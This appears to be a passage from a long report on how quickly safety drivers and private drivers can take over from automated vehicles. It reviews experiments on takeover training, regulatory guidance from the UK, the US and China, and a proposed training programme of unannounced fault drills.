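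A takeover can also interrupt a manoeuvre that the automation is carrying out correctly. In some vehicles, touching the brake pedal switches the automation off entirely. If the automation is braking at 6 m/s² and the operator only rests a foot on the pedal, the car may slow less than if the operator had not touched it. At 20 m/s, a car travels ten metres in half a second without braking. An operator who feels the car already braking hard should either leave it alone or brake harder, and needs to know how their vehicle responds to a light press.

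Test organisations have another reason to discourage early takeovers, because a driver who intervenes early prevents them from seeing what the automation would have done. Tesla has had a team for "critical intervention" tests, whose members let the software handle everything and step in only to prevent a collision, according to The Drive's *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever*. None of the nine current and former test drivers interviewed had been in a crash related to the software, but so small a group is weak evidence that waiting is safe. Telling drivers to wait also leaves less margin for a slow response.

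Schwall and colleagues explain how Waymo recovers much of the lost information. Engineers give the car's software the recorded sensor data and the car's exact position and speed just before the takeover, then simulate what the car would have done in the next few seconds. If the simulated car overlaps with another road user's recorded path, they use a model of human behaviour to estimate how that person would have reacted.

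In 27 cases from 2019, the simulation ended in a contact that the operator's takeover had apparently prevented. In one, a car was coming the wrong way down the road late at night. The simulated Waymo car stopped in its lane, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. For more than 99.9% of all takeovers, the simulation ended without contact, but only a tiny fraction of takeovers had anything to do with safety, so this figure doesn't measure how often emergency takeovers were needless.

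Schwall and colleagues describe such simulations as informative but not definitive. The simulations depend on assumptions about how other people react, and they would probably omit any object that the car's sensors missed. A closed track with a dummy obstacle is a better place to test for silent failures of that kind than a public road where the driver waits to see what the automation does.

### Response time in the safety case for road testing

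An individual operator can follow all these rules and still fail if the vehicle leaves too little time. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore look at the operator and the vehicle as one system. They propose that a company should set out a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for how human supervision keeps its road tests safe. It has to support three claims:

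- The supervisor is alert and able to respond to a failure in time.
- The supervisor deals with the failure adequately.
- The automation fails in ways that a human can effectively supervise.

The company must therefore demonstrate that operators respond quickly enough, and to do so it must know what kinds of failure to expect. A two-second delay is good enough when a car fails to brake on an empty motorway, but far too long when it swerves into oncoming traffic. Koopman goes further in the essay on Level 2 cars, and regards misbehaviour too sudden for an ordinary driver to correct as a design defect for which nobody should blame the driver.

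Koopman and Osyk point out that the rate of failures with consequences includes the automation's failure rate multiplied by the fraction of those failures that the supervisor doesn't correct. If a car fails once in 1,000 miles and the supervisor misses one failure in 1,000, one failure in a million miles goes uncorrected. If better software fails only once in 10,000 miles, but the supervisor now has little to do and misses one failure in 50, the rate of uncorrected failures doubles to one in 500,000 miles, although the software is ten times better. These numbers are invented, but Koopman and Osyk have the same concern.

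The supervisor's miss rate depends partly on the delay. In the illustrative distribution above, 5% of responses take longer than 3.4 seconds. If boredom raised the median from 1.5 to 2 seconds, with the same spread, 14% would take longer than that. The half-second increase in the median would nearly triple the number of failures that the supervisor corrects too late.

A test organisation can decide where and how fast to drive by comparing the time available in each kind of failure it expects with a slow but realistic delay for its own drivers, such as the 99th percentile. If the delay is longer than the time available, it can lower the speed, make the automation brake earlier, or keep that test on a closed track. It also has to repeat the comparison as the software improves, because drivers may respond more slowly than they did in the early months of testing.

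## What experiments show about training drivers to take over

Training can make drivers respond to a takeover request about one to two seconds sooner, at least in a simulator soon after the lesson. That gain is large compared with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds that Liang and colleagues calculated, and a car at 30 m/s travels 30 to 60 metres in that time. But in most of the experiments, drivers were prompted to take over. There is much less evidence on whether training helps them notice a failure by themselves or start to act earlier.

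### Knowledge and practice

Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, tried to separate the effect of knowing about takeovers from the effect of practising them. They recruited 48 people aged 18 to 30 who had held a licence for no more than a year, and divided them into three groups of 16. Everyone first drove the simulator and received one takeover request. The groups then had different training:

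- **Baseline.** These drivers learned only the basics of using the system.
- **Knowledge and attitude.** These drivers discussed recent crashes involving automation, and learned what a Level 3 system cannot do and how a demanding task slows the return to driving. They also learned what Chinese law holds them responsible for.
- **Knowledge, attitude and practice.** These drivers had the same lessons, then learned to look around, take control, and watch the traffic while choosing a manoeuvre. They rehearsed this four times, with feedback on their response time and accuracy after each attempt.

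In the test, each driver received four requests to take over on a road with a 120 km/h limit, either six or ten seconds before reaching roadworks or thick fog. Before each request, the driver did sums or a memory task on a screen. The researchers measured the time from the request until the driver switched the automation off.

On average, the knowledge-and-attitude group did this 0.85 seconds sooner than the baseline group, and the practice group did it 0.82 seconds sooner. Four practice takeovers therefore brought no further gain in speed, although each estimate has a margin of error of nearly half a second, so practice may still have made a small difference in either direction.

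Practice did seem to help in other ways. Drivers who had practised found the takeovers less demanding than the other two groups did. They also stayed an average of 11 centimetres closer to the centre of the lane than the baseline group. But they did not keep to their lane significantly better than the knowledge-and-attitude group, so it is unclear whether the practice itself improved their lane keeping.

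Before the request, while the automation was driving, the practice group also looked at the mirrors and roadsides more than the other groups did, though the share of time they spent on the mirrors was less than half a percentage point higher. They scanned a wider area than the other groups only while doing the sums, which they could interrupt whenever they liked. During the memory task, whose pace they could not control, all three groups scanned about equally wide areas.

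Trained drivers also spent less of their time looking at the other task's screen. Compared with the baseline group, the share was about 15 percentage points lower in the knowledge-and-attitude group and 23 points lower in the practice group. This probably explains part of their quicker response, since a driver who is already looking at the road can react sooner. Watching the road is a safe habit, but a Level 3 system allows drivers to look away, and they may do so more on their daily commute than they did half an hour after a lesson on fatal crashes.

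### The first takeover

Practice appears to make more difference to people who have never taken over before. Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020), in *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, tested 84 people who knew little or nothing about such cars. One group had no training, and three groups trained for about an hour each. The first of these three watched videos and read explanations. The other two received the same material in a virtual-reality headset and practised takeovers there, one with a game controller and the other with a steering wheel and pedals.

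They then drove a simulated Level 3 car and watched a nature series on a tablet until the car signaled them to take over, ten seconds before it would reach a blocked lane.

| Training | Mean time at first critical takeover | Standard deviation | Score on knowledge test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.63 s | 2.23 s | 32% |
| Video and text | 3.72 s | 1.35 s | 46% |
| Headset and game controller | 2.94 s | 0.53 s | 63% |
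| Headset, wheel and pedals | 2.83 s | 0.95 s | 66% |

The times also varied less after training, which may matter more than the lower average. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, one untrained driver in twenty would need more than 8.8 seconds, compared with 4.6 seconds for those who practised with a wheel and pedals. Training would shorten the response by more than four seconds for the slowest drivers, compared with 1.8 seconds for the average driver. Groups of about 20 people are too small to measure such slow responses directly, so these figures are only an indication.

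Drivers who had practised with a game controller took over as quickly as those who had practised with a wheel and pedals, but only the wheel-and-pedals group kept a steadier position in the lane after their first critical takeover. This fits the Stanford experiment on altered steering, and it suggests that drivers can learn to respond promptly on fairly crude equipment but need realistic controls to learn how to handle the car afterwards.

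In the experiment by Ebnali and colleagues, the groups no longer differed in takeover time by the second critical takeover, because the untrained drivers had learned from the first. Much of the gain in speed seems to come from experiencing a single takeover. This may explain why four practice takeovers did not make drivers faster in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, where all the drivers had experienced a takeover before their training began.

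Untrained drivers soon catch up, but that doesn't mean they can do without training. In the simulator, they face a second critical takeover within the same session. On the road, the first may be the only one, and an untrained driver's response to it would be the slowest and most variable.

### What drivers learn from repetition

Regular use of automation also gives drivers practice, but some of what they learn is harmful. *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles* (Shaw, Large and Burnett, 2020) describes an earlier experiment at the University of Nottingham in which people drove a simulated automated car every day for a week. On the first day, they swerved noticeably in the ten seconds after taking control. By the end of the week they steered better, but they also spent more time on their own activities while the car drove, and less time getting back into the driving when prompted to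 take over.

These drivers improved at the part of the takeover where they could feel their mistakes. Nothing happened when they neglected their mirrors, so they had no reason to stop. A year of uneventful planned handovers could have the same effect, and training has to counteract it.

### The CHAT routine

Shaw and colleagues developed a routine for taking control called CHAT, for "check, assess, takeover". Drivers first check the car's interior, the mirrors and the blind spot. They then assess their own speed and position and what other vehicles are likely to do, and take control only after that. The researchers hoped that the routine would become as automatic as "mirror, signal, manoeuvre", which British learner drivers are taught.

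Eleven experienced drivers learned the takeover routine from a 15-minute presentation with a recorded commentary, and 13 others spent 15 minutes reading a user manual. Everyone then had a short practice drive that included a handover. In the test, the drivers did whatever they liked for about ten minutes while the car drove along a dual carriageway. The car then gave them 60 seconds' notice to prepare, during which another car drove close behind, plainly visible in the mirrors. After a ten-second countdown, they took control and had to change lanes and leave at the next exit.

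| | CHAT training | User manual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First look at the road or mirrors | After 7.3 s | After 21.3 s |
| From that look to the last glance at their own activity | 1.8 s | 11.2 s |
| Mirror checks before taking control | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Noticed the tailgating car | 10 of 11 | 3 of 13 |
| From last mirror check to start of lane change | 4.3 s | 2.2 s |

These are large differences for a 15-minute presentation, but they mainly show that people will check their mirrors soon after being told to. Chance may also have contributed, because five of the 11 CHAT drivers were not busy with anything when the notice came, compared with three of the 13 others.

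Shaw and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in steering, lane position or the closest approach to other vehicles after drivers took control. The experiment had so few participants that it was likely to detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. The tailgating car also slowed down and dropped out of sight just as the driver took control, so having noticed it gave drivers no advantage.

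The routine suits a planned handover, in which looking up after 7.3 seconds still leaves most of a minute. In an emergency, it puts the most urgent action last. In the opening example, the car is 150 metres from a stopped lorry at 30 m/s, and full braking has to begin within about 3.1 seconds. If each mirror check takes half a second, nine checks take 4.5 seconds, and by then the car is 15 metres from the lorry. Drivers would probably cut the routine short if they saw the lorry, but the experiment did not test this because it included no emergency. Drivers who had learned the routine reported feeling more time pressure than the others, even with a minute to prepare.

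Skipping the checks altogether is dangerous too, but drivers need the mirrors mainly for changing lanes, so in an emergency it makes more sense to brake first and check before steering.

A mirror check also goes out of date. The CHAT drivers started the lane change 4.3 seconds after their last check, and in that time a car closing at 5 m/s comes 21 metres nearer. They partly made up for this by looking again more often during the lane change.

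### Teaching what the automation cannot do

To prepare Level 2 drivers for situations that the car cannot handle, manufacturers usually list the system's limits in the manual.

Few people learn the full list of an automated system's limits. *Driver Training Research and Guidelines for Automated Vehicle Technology* (Manser, Noble and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment at Virginia Tech in which 40 people sat in a parked Tesla and either read the relevant part of the manual or worked through an interactive course. Only four of them could then pick out every situation in which the adaptive cruise control might not work as expected, and only one could do so for the lane keeping. Partly correct answers counted as wrong. After six uneventful laps of a test track, the results were no better, but the drivers rated their familiarity with the technology at about 5 out of 7, up from 3.5 before the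 drive.

The type of training made little difference to what drivers knew and none to how they behaved. A companion experiment in a Texas simulator tested 30 people aged 55 or over, comparing videos, a demonstration by an instructor and no training. Neither type of training made them better at following another car. Neither experiment included an emergency takeover, so they do not show whether training helps in one.

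Training drivers about their own responsibility may work better than training them about the system's limits. Wang and colleagues cite DeGuzman and Donmez (2024), who found that people took over sooner after the responsibility training. Learning about the limits also made people less interested in using the system, particularly those who were new to it. People may have taken over sooner because a list of limits helps only if the driver remembers the right one at the right moment, whereas the duty to watch the road applies everywhere. But drivers who learn only about their responsibility don't learn where trouble is likely, so they probably need some of both kinds of training.

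Drivers can also learn when not to switch the automation on. Merriman, Revell and Plant tested this at the University of Southampton with 45 drivers and a simulated car that had some Level 4 abilities (*Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, 2023). One group watched 20 video clips of road scenes, decided whether the automation would be safe to use in each, and then read the correct answer. They also learned an acronym for the steps of switching it on. A second group read a manual, and a third had no training.

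The video group and the manual group made about equally good decisions, and both did better than the untrained drivers. The video group found the decisions easier and understood the system's limits better. The experiment did not test takeovers, but a driver who leaves the automation off at a difficult junction does not need to take over there.

### Learning from mistakes

In *Improving Drivers' Behaviour When Partial Driving Automation Fails*, Ebadi (2020) turned the list of limits into an exercise. Twelve people worked through 14 situations on a computer, each shown as a series of seven pictures from the driver's seat. Half of the situations, such as a construction zone or an oversized lorry sticking out into the lane, were too difficult for a Level 2 system. Trainees had to click a button to take control when necessary. If they failed to do so, the program explained why the car could not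 handle the situation and let them try again.

Twelve others read extracts from a manual and answered questions on them, and another 12 had lessons on unrelated features such as parking sensors. Everyone then drove a simulated Level 2 car through ten situations, seven of which required them to take over.

| Training | Took control in time | Average time before the hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer exercise | 92% | 7.05 s |
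| Manual | 27% | 1.93 s |
| Unrelated features | 24% | 1.83 s |

None of the people who had done the exercise took control in the three harmless situations, so they had not simply learned to distrust the car in every situation. Reading the manual helped hardly more than the lessons on parking sensors, even though its readers had just answered questions about the system's limits.

The last column shows takeovers about five seconds earlier on average after the exercise, but this may be because more people took over in time, rather than because they did so sooner. The statistics include a value for each of the 252 drives that required a takeover, so the averages must cover the drives in which nobody took control in time. If Ebadi counted those as zero seconds, the drivers who did take over did so about 7.7 seconds before the hazard in the exercise group, 7.1 in the manual group and 7.7 in the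 group given unrelated lessons.

That would still be a valuable result, because never taking over is worse than taking over late. But the test drive closely resembled the exercise and followed it immediately. Both included a construction zone, an oversized lorry and a junction. The experiment therefore does not show how well trainees would recognise kinds of failure that the exercise did not cover.

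Practice with takeover requests may not prepare drivers for silent failures either, since it teaches them to respond to a signal that silent failures don't give. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) studied both requested takeovers and ones that drivers chose to make, and recommends investigating whether each type needs its own training.

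### Trust after training

The experiments suggest that teachers do not need to make drivers trust the automation less to keep them alert. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the three groups trusted the system about equally, but the trained drivers responded sooner. In Ebadi's experiment, people who had done the computer exercise took over far more often than those who had learned about unrelated features, and they finished with more trust in the automation.

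More trust is not always a good sign, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor way to judge whether training has worked. In the CHAT experiment, trust rose significantly among the drivers who had read the manual, most of whom had failed to notice a car close behind them. Trust did not change significantly among the drivers who had learned the routine.

### Retention and real roads

All these experiments tested people on the day they were trained. Ebnali and colleagues offered a half-hour break between the training and the drive. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the immediate effect, and suggest testing drivers again weeks or months later. Nobody yet knows whether trained drivers still respond sooner after several months. Ebnali and colleagues recommend periodic refresher training, because critical takeovers are too rare for drivers to master through everyday use.

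There is little evidence from real roads, but it is encouraging. In *On-Road Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Training*, Sportillo, Paljic and Ojeda (2019) tested people in a car that simulated automation using the Wizard-of-Oz method. Their results suggest that training in virtual or augmented reality can improve reaction times to takeover requests on the road. Attention training can also carry over to ordinary driving. In a field study that Wang and colleagues cite, new drivers who had learned to keep their eyes on the road looked away for 2.5 seconds or longer in 42% of situations, compared with 60% for drivers who had taken a placebo course.

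Participants also knew that they would probably have to take over. Wang and colleagues described the possible takeovers beforehand, and Shaw and colleagues told drivers that a request would come. Ebadi's drivers did not know when the automation would reach its limits, but it did so in seven of ten situations. According to the estimate used in the Leeds experiment on silent failures, an unexpected takeover takes about one second longer than a practised one. That is slightly more time than trained drivers gained in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Training might also reduce the surprise, but these experiments could not measure that.

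The participants were mostly private drivers in their early twenties, and none of the experiments trained professional safety drivers or remote operators. A safety driver has to stay attentive through a whole shift, and the driver in the Tempe crash was watching her phone despite her training. A 20-minute test drive is too short to show much about whether drivers can stay attentive that long.

### Whether anyone has taught the delay

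None of these experiments taught people what the total delay consists of or how far the car travels during it. Wang and colleagues came closest by telling drivers their response time after each practice attempt. A trainee who sees a figure of two or three seconds learns that a takeover is not instant, but that figure covers only the part of the delay between the request and disengagement.

The experiments also did not test whether people who understand the delay act earlier. When a car issues a takeover request, the takeover begins with that request, and the driver can only respond faster or slower. Drivers in the computer-based experiment could choose when to take over, but their training covered which situations required a takeover, not how early to begin.

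Teaching drivers about the delay could work, because a driver who knows how far the car travels before it stops can choose beforehand where to act, and this takes judgement more than a practised movement. But drivers in the Stanford experiment steered badly even though they knew that their steering had changed, so an explanation without practice may not be enough.

In a direct test, researchers would give two groups the same practice takeovers but teach only one of them about the delay. Weeks later, both groups would face silent failures mixed with situations that the car handles correctly. The researchers would record how far from the hazard the brakes took effect and how often people intervened needlessly. Measuring reaction time alone would not be enough, because a driver who has learned to start 50 metres earlier may react no faster than before.

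## Building a training programme for operators

Organisations that test automated vehicles have several guides to training safety drivers. The guides all recommend that drivers practise taking control, but few mention the delay in doing so, and they mostly leave each organisation to decide what delay is acceptable.

### What the guidance asks for

The UK Code is not law, but failing to follow it may count against an organisation in court. The UK government expects safety drivers to be trained in the transition between modes, and to know when they may need to intervene and what to do when they take control. The vehicle should give them "sufficient notice" and let them retake control "quickly and easily", but the Code does not quantify either. It mentions the delay only for remote trials, where operators need training in handling communication or control latency. It also recommends that organisations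 consider how to measure their drivers' performance, but does not suggest a measure.

BSI, the UK's national standards body, goes into more detail in its guide PAS 1884, *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling* (2021). The guide covers training on handover points, unexpected vehicle behaviour and the criteria for aborting a trial, as well as skills tests, refreshers and records. Its published scope does not mention delay. It also leaves out remote operators who cannot see the vehicle directly, although they face an extra delay.

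The UK government expects every trial to have a safety case that covers training. BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026) sets out requirements for such safety cases when the safety driver is in the vehicle. A UK organisation could use its safety case to show that its drivers can switch to manual driving in the time available.

In the United States, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a training plan for safety drivers in Level 4 and Level 5 prototypes in November 2019, with Uber among the contributors (AVSC, 2019). SAE International (2020) incorporated content from this plan into J3018, its recommended practice for road tests with a safety driver on board. *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024) recommends J3018 as a minimum, but criticises it for seeming to assume that training is enough to make road tests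 acceptably safe. It also calls the standard "a bit light" on measuring whether safety drivers reduce the risk.

The binding rules in California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* require a company to give its test drivers behind-the-wheel instruction on what the system can and cannot do, and practice in recovering from hazardous situations. The instruction must also match the driver's experience to the maturity of the technology. Test drivers must be able to take over "immediately", although nobody can do so without any delay.

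| Guidance | What it covers about delay | Standard for taking control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK government | Latency in remote trials | "Sufficient notice", with no figure |
| *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling* | Handover points, but no mention of delay in the published scope | Skills tests, with no takeover time in the published scope |
| AVSC | Stopping distances, and slower reactions when tired | Tests on a closed course, with no takeover time |
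| California DMV | Average and maximum latency, and response times, for remote assistance | "Immediately", with no figure |

The Californian latency requirement comes closest to a measurable standard. A company that wants to test or operate driverless vehicles must report these latencies in its safety case and describe how it tested that its operations can cope with them. The safety case must also summarise how remote assistance is activated, including response times. But the rule sets no maximum for either the latencies or the response times.

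### Training for private drivers

China is beginning to require training for private drivers. Wang and colleagues report that, after several fatal crashes, the Ministry of Public Security issued guidelines in 2025 requiring carmakers to train users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems. A mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also includes requirements for user training, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation* describes an earlier draft that required the car to confirm at each start that the driver had completed the training.

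Such a check can show that somebody finished a course, but not that they can take control in time. The experiments described earlier suggest that a course that only lists the system's limits will achieve little. A better short course might let buyers feel how the car releases control while driving on private ground, then give them one unexpected takeover in a simulator. Even one is worth including, since much of the gain in takeover speed seems to come from the first.

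American organisations offer advice on training private drivers. Wang and colleagues report that the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators recommends teaching drivers the limits of automation, how to switch it on and off, and the risk of relying on it too much. The National Academies' *Evaluating and Delivering Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education* (2025) helps organisations that want to inform drivers set specific objectives, develop materials and make a plan.

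### What each stage of training can teach about delay

Under the AVSC plan, trainees must pass a written and a practical test before they start on the automation, and again before they supervise it on public roads.

Trainees begin in the classroom with traffic law and vehicle dynamics, and return there later to learn about the sensors, the system's limits and how to tell whether the automation is on. An instructor can introduce the delay in taking over control by having trainees calculate a stopping distance in the classroom, first for braking alone and then with two or three seconds of travel at the initial speed added. The lesson on sensors is a good time to explain that the system cannot warn of a hazard it has not detected.

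Trainees also practise manual driving on a closed course, including evasive manoeuvres and keeping control afterwards. They can feel how long the car takes to respond to braking and steering. The instructor can time how long each trainee takes to brake manually for a sudden obstacle, then compare this with the same test under automation to see roughly how much time supervising the system adds for that person.

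The next exercises use the automation on a closed course, where people act out scripted traffic situations and the instructors know what the vehicle will do. Trainees can learn where the vehicle normally starts to brake or turn, so they can recognise when it is late. But if they only see the vehicle succeed, they may learn to wait for it to act.

The next stage is fault injection, in which instructors deliberately create situations that the automation cannot handle or run it in a degraded state. This is the best stage for teaching the delay, because trainees experience all of it, from the start of the fault to the vehicle's response. AVSC also recommends frequent, random exercises to test trainees' responses and make them more aware of their own attention. Instructors can use a simulator for faults that might injure someone, though it cannot fully reproduce the feel of the vehicle.

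Trainees then drive on public roads under supervision, in increasingly complex traffic. They may start as co-drivers or observers. Instructors must never inject faults on public roads, so they can't use this stage to measure how trainees respond to a failure, but they can use it to teach trainees to choose where to act. A trainee might say aloud, "If it isn't slowing by that sign, I'll brake", and the instructor can check whether the sign leaves enough distance to brake.

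In refresher training, drivers return to the closed course to practise skills they rarely use on the road, such as responding to injected faults and making evasive manoeuvres. AVSC does not say how often this should happen. An organisation could start with a short interval and lengthen it only if drivers' measured delay has not grown between sessions.

### A programme built around the delay

The following programme combines the guidance with the experiments and calculations described earlier. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the figures in the examples are illustrative.

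The programme starts by measuring each trainee's delay in the vehicle they will supervise. On a closed course, an instructor triggers a fault, and the vehicle records when the fault began, when the trainee braked or steered, when the automation released control and when the vehicle began to respond effectively. The UK government's Code for vehicle trials recommends recording similar data at least ten times a second. That is too slow here, because it allows an error of a tenth of a second, which could be as long as the automation takes to release control. Recording 50 times a second, as the Code suggests for incidents, would be better.

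Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The trainee presses the brake 1.3 seconds after the fault begins, the automation releases control 0.1 seconds later, and the brakes take effect 0.4 seconds after that. The total delay is 1.8 seconds. The instructor can use cones on the track to mark the 27 metres the car covered before it began to brake and the further 16 metres it needed to stop. Trainees could first place the cones where they think the car began to brake and where it stopped, to show how accurately they judge the distances.

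A handful of drills won't show how slow a trainee's slowest responses can be. The organisation can pool the results from all its drivers to estimate this, and use each trainee's results to find people who are consistently slow.

Next, trainees rehearse every way of taking control: braking lightly and hard, steering, pressing the accelerator, and using the button, stalk or emergency stop. After each input, they say which functions are still on, then check the display. They should also practise inputs that fail, such as pressing a button too briefly, so they recognise a failed takeover and know to brake. Attendants on a shuttle without a steering wheel need to start from where they normally stand, so the measured time includes reaching for the controller.

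The training depends on controls that work every time. *SAE J3018 for operational safety* recommends that the emergency button and all other takeover functions conform to ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, even if the experimental automation does not.

### Unannounced faults

If every approach to an obstacle includes a fault, trainees just wait for it to start. The instructor should therefore mix faults at random with many approaches that the automation handles correctly, so that trainees don't know whether a fault is coming or which one it will be. Some faults should come with a warning and others without. The faults could include a failure to brake, a slow drift, a sudden swerve, and a loss of steering while the speed control stays on.

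The final test should include at least one kind of fault that trainees have not practised. Otherwise a trainee could pass by remembering the exercises, which was a possible weakness of the computer-based training described earlier.

Even when faults are random, trainees know they are in a training session. An organisation could get closer to real surprise by hiding a few drills in routine software tests on a closed course, after telling drivers in general terms that this may happen. Without results from such drills, it could add about a second to the measured delay, which is the allowance for surprise in the Leeds study of silent failures.

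The drills must not endanger the trainee. The organisation can use soft dummies, start at low speed, give the instructor a separate brake and practise the most dangerous faults only in the simulator. Remote operators need similar drills that reproduce the delay in their communication link.

### Acting before certainty

Trainees also have to practise intervening while they still think the automation will probably cope. For example, a car approaching a dummy at 15 m/s normally starts braking 38 metres away, as in the red-light example earlier. A trainee with a foot over the brake, who needs 0.8 seconds for movement, release and brake build-up, must start to press it at least 28 metres away to stop in time. The instructor marks both points with cones, which the car passes about 0.6 seconds apart.

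In most runs the car brakes normally, in some it brakes slightly late, and in a few it does not brake at all. Trainees will probably find it hard to tell these apart in time. The instructor can then have them start braking gently at 50 metres, before the car normally would. They learn how much distance this gains and that a needless intervention on an empty track does very little harm. The instructor should count every such intervention as correct, even if it proves needless.

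Planned handovers need a separate routine. When the vehicle gives plenty of notice, the driver can put things away, check the mirrors and take control calmly. In most emergencies, the driver should brake in lane first, then look around, and change lanes only if the next one is clear. Instructors should mix both situations in one session, so that trainees also practise choosing between the routines. In some drills, stopping should be the wrong response. For example, an attendant in a stopped shuttle could face a lorry reversing slowly towards a dummy vehicle, and have to sound the horn or move the shuttle in time.

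### Retesting after software changes

A software update can invalidate what a driver has learned. In the last example, the automation normally braked at 3 m/s². If an update raises this to 4 m/s², the automation starts braking 28 metres from the dummy instead of 38. The time between the normal braking point and the last moment for emergency braking to take effect falls from 1.4 seconds to 0.8. The driver needs all 0.8 seconds to move, release the automation and build up brake force, which leaves no time to notice a failure.

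At first, drivers who are used to the old version will intervene needlessly, because the car seems to be braking late. As they get used to the new version, they may learn to wait longer, which is more dangerous.

AVSC recommends a briefing at least once a day on software updates since the crew's last test. Drivers should also take written tests on the current hardware and software. But a briefing can't give drivers a feel for a new braking point. Any update that affects braking, steering, alerts or the release of control should therefore require a short session on the closed course, while a briefing may be enough for a correction to the map. Organisations should record the software version with each driver's results, because a delay measured on one version may not apply to the next.

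### Pass criteria

Trainees should meet all the criteria below in the same drill, because a trainee tested on reaction time alone could score well by swerving quickly without looking.

| Criterion | What the trainee must do |
| --- | --- |
| Timing | Act early enough to avoid the obstacle, with an allowance for surprise |
| Control | Stay in lane, or check before leaving it, and keep the vehicle stable |
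| Mode | State correctly which automated functions are still on |
| Judgement | Intervene on reasonable suspicion, as gently as the situation allows |

Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s fails to respond to a dummy 60 metres ahead. One trainee's total delay is 1.2 seconds, but he swerves into another lane without looking, and there is a dummy motorcycle in it. Another trainee's delay is two seconds, but she brakes in her lane and stops 14 metres short of the dummy. The slower trainee does better, although a reaction-time test would rank her second.

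Her result still leaves little margin if surprise slows her down. With one more second of delay, she would hit the dummy at about 14 km/h. At 13 m/s (47 km/h), she would stop about nine metres short even with the extra second. The organisation could restrict her to lower speeds until further practice shortens her delay, or train her to act earlier.

The number of drills matters as much as the criteria. A trainee who would fail in one emergency out of ten has a 35% chance of passing ten drills in a row, but only about a 4% chance of passing 30. If only one approach in ten includes a fault and each approach takes two minutes, 30 drills take ten hours of driving. Organisations can spread the drills over training and refreshers, and run some in a simulator. It makes sense to limit new drivers to slower or simpler tests until they have completed enough drills.

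### Breaks and working hours

Passing the course does not keep a driver attentive months later. AVSC recommends a baseline of a 15-minute break for every two hours with the automation on. The organisation should adjust this to the roads, the maturity of the system and how well rested the driver is, and drivers should feel free to stop whenever they need to.

AVSC acknowledges that no definitive research shows how long a safety driver's shift should be. It suggests borrowing limits from other jobs, such as eight or nine hours of flight time for American pilots and ten or eleven hours of driving for commercial drivers. But limits on ordinary driving may be too generous, because a safety driver may have nothing to do for hours, whereas a lorry driver has to steer all the time. California requires test drivers of heavy automated lorries to follow the usual rules on working hours, but the test-driver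 sections of its regulations set no such limit for cars.

A company could test its own drivers by injecting faults on a closed course after 20, 60 and 110 minutes of supervision, and schedule breaks more often if they become slower to take control. Breaks alone cannot prevent inattention early in a shift, since the Uber in Tempe had been driving itself for only 19 minutes when it crashed.

### A second person and attention monitoring

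A second crew member can watch the vehicle's systems and take notes, so the safety driver can keep their eyes on the road. TRL's *Smart Mobility Living Lab Shared Research Programme* (2019) describes a trial in Greenwich, London, in which a software engineer monitored the systems from the back and a steward recorded incidents from the front passenger seat. Any of the three could suspend or abort the session under criteria agreed beforehand. The roads had a 5 mph limit. At that speed, a car with a total delay of 2.5 seconds stops within about six metres.

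AVSC recommends a crew of at least two during early testing, when the system is likely to fail most often. That makes sense for the workload, but the driver's attention is more likely to lapse later, when failures are rare. An organisation that wants to remove the second crew member, as Uber did before the Tempe crash, should first show that its drivers respond to unannounced faults as quickly alone as they do with a second person.

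AVSC considers attention monitoring more important as the technology matures. It recommends recording the driver and, depending on the system under test, giving immediate warnings about alertness, gaze, head position and hands. If there are no immediate warnings, someone should review the recordings periodically. Immediate warnings are safer because they reach drivers while they are still distracted, for example by a phone. A camera cannot detect excessive trust, so unannounced drills are still necessary.

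The monitoring system must be reliable before it goes on public roads. AVSC also bans personal electronic devices for the safety driver, and for the co-driver while the automation is on. It prohibits eating and headphones, and allows only conversation about safe operation of the vehicle.

### No blame for early intervention

If an employer criticises drivers for every needless takeover, they will wait until they are certain one is needed. AVSC recommends encouraging test staff to raise safety concerns openly and, after each trip, documenting every unplanned intervention and its outcome. The organisation should use these records to improve the automation and the training, not to rank drivers by how rarely they intervene.

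Managers should not accept every action a driver takes. A driver who swerved without checking may need more training, and one who used a phone has broken a rule. But if a driver braked gently because the car seemed late to brake, the manager should treat the intervention as part of the job, even if a simulation later shows that the car would have stopped. Managers should review late interventions as carefully as unnecessary ones, even when no harm resulted, because a driver who waits too long may wait longer next time.

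### Can training rescue the role?

Critics can argue that no course will fix a job that people are badly suited to. People are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours, and they get worse at it as the automation improves. The safety driver in Tempe had completed several weeks of training and knew how to respond. On this view, more training mainly gives companies someone to blame when the system fails.

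Training can teach an attentive driver to use the right control and to start early enough. There is no reason to expect a driver to learn either by watching a car that almost never fails. Inattention also contributes to the delay, and the critics are right that a lesson cannot make someone attentive for a whole career. Breaks, a second crew member and monitoring are better suited to keeping the driver attentive.

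Trained drivers do catch some failures. Waymo's simulations of takeovers, described earlier, found cases in which the operator had apparently prevented a contact. The simulations don't show how many failures operators missed or how much their training contributed.

Removing the safety driver is unsafe while the automation is immature. The California DMV requires most companies to complete at least 50,000 automated miles with a test driver, or 500,000 for heavy lorries, before they can apply to test without one. For those miles, the practical choice is whether to measure the driver's delay in taking control or assume it.

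Unannounced drills can also show where critics of human supervision are right. If well-trained, rested drivers still respond too late to a certain kind of failure, the company knows that human supervision does not make that test safe. A course that only certifies attendance would not reveal this.

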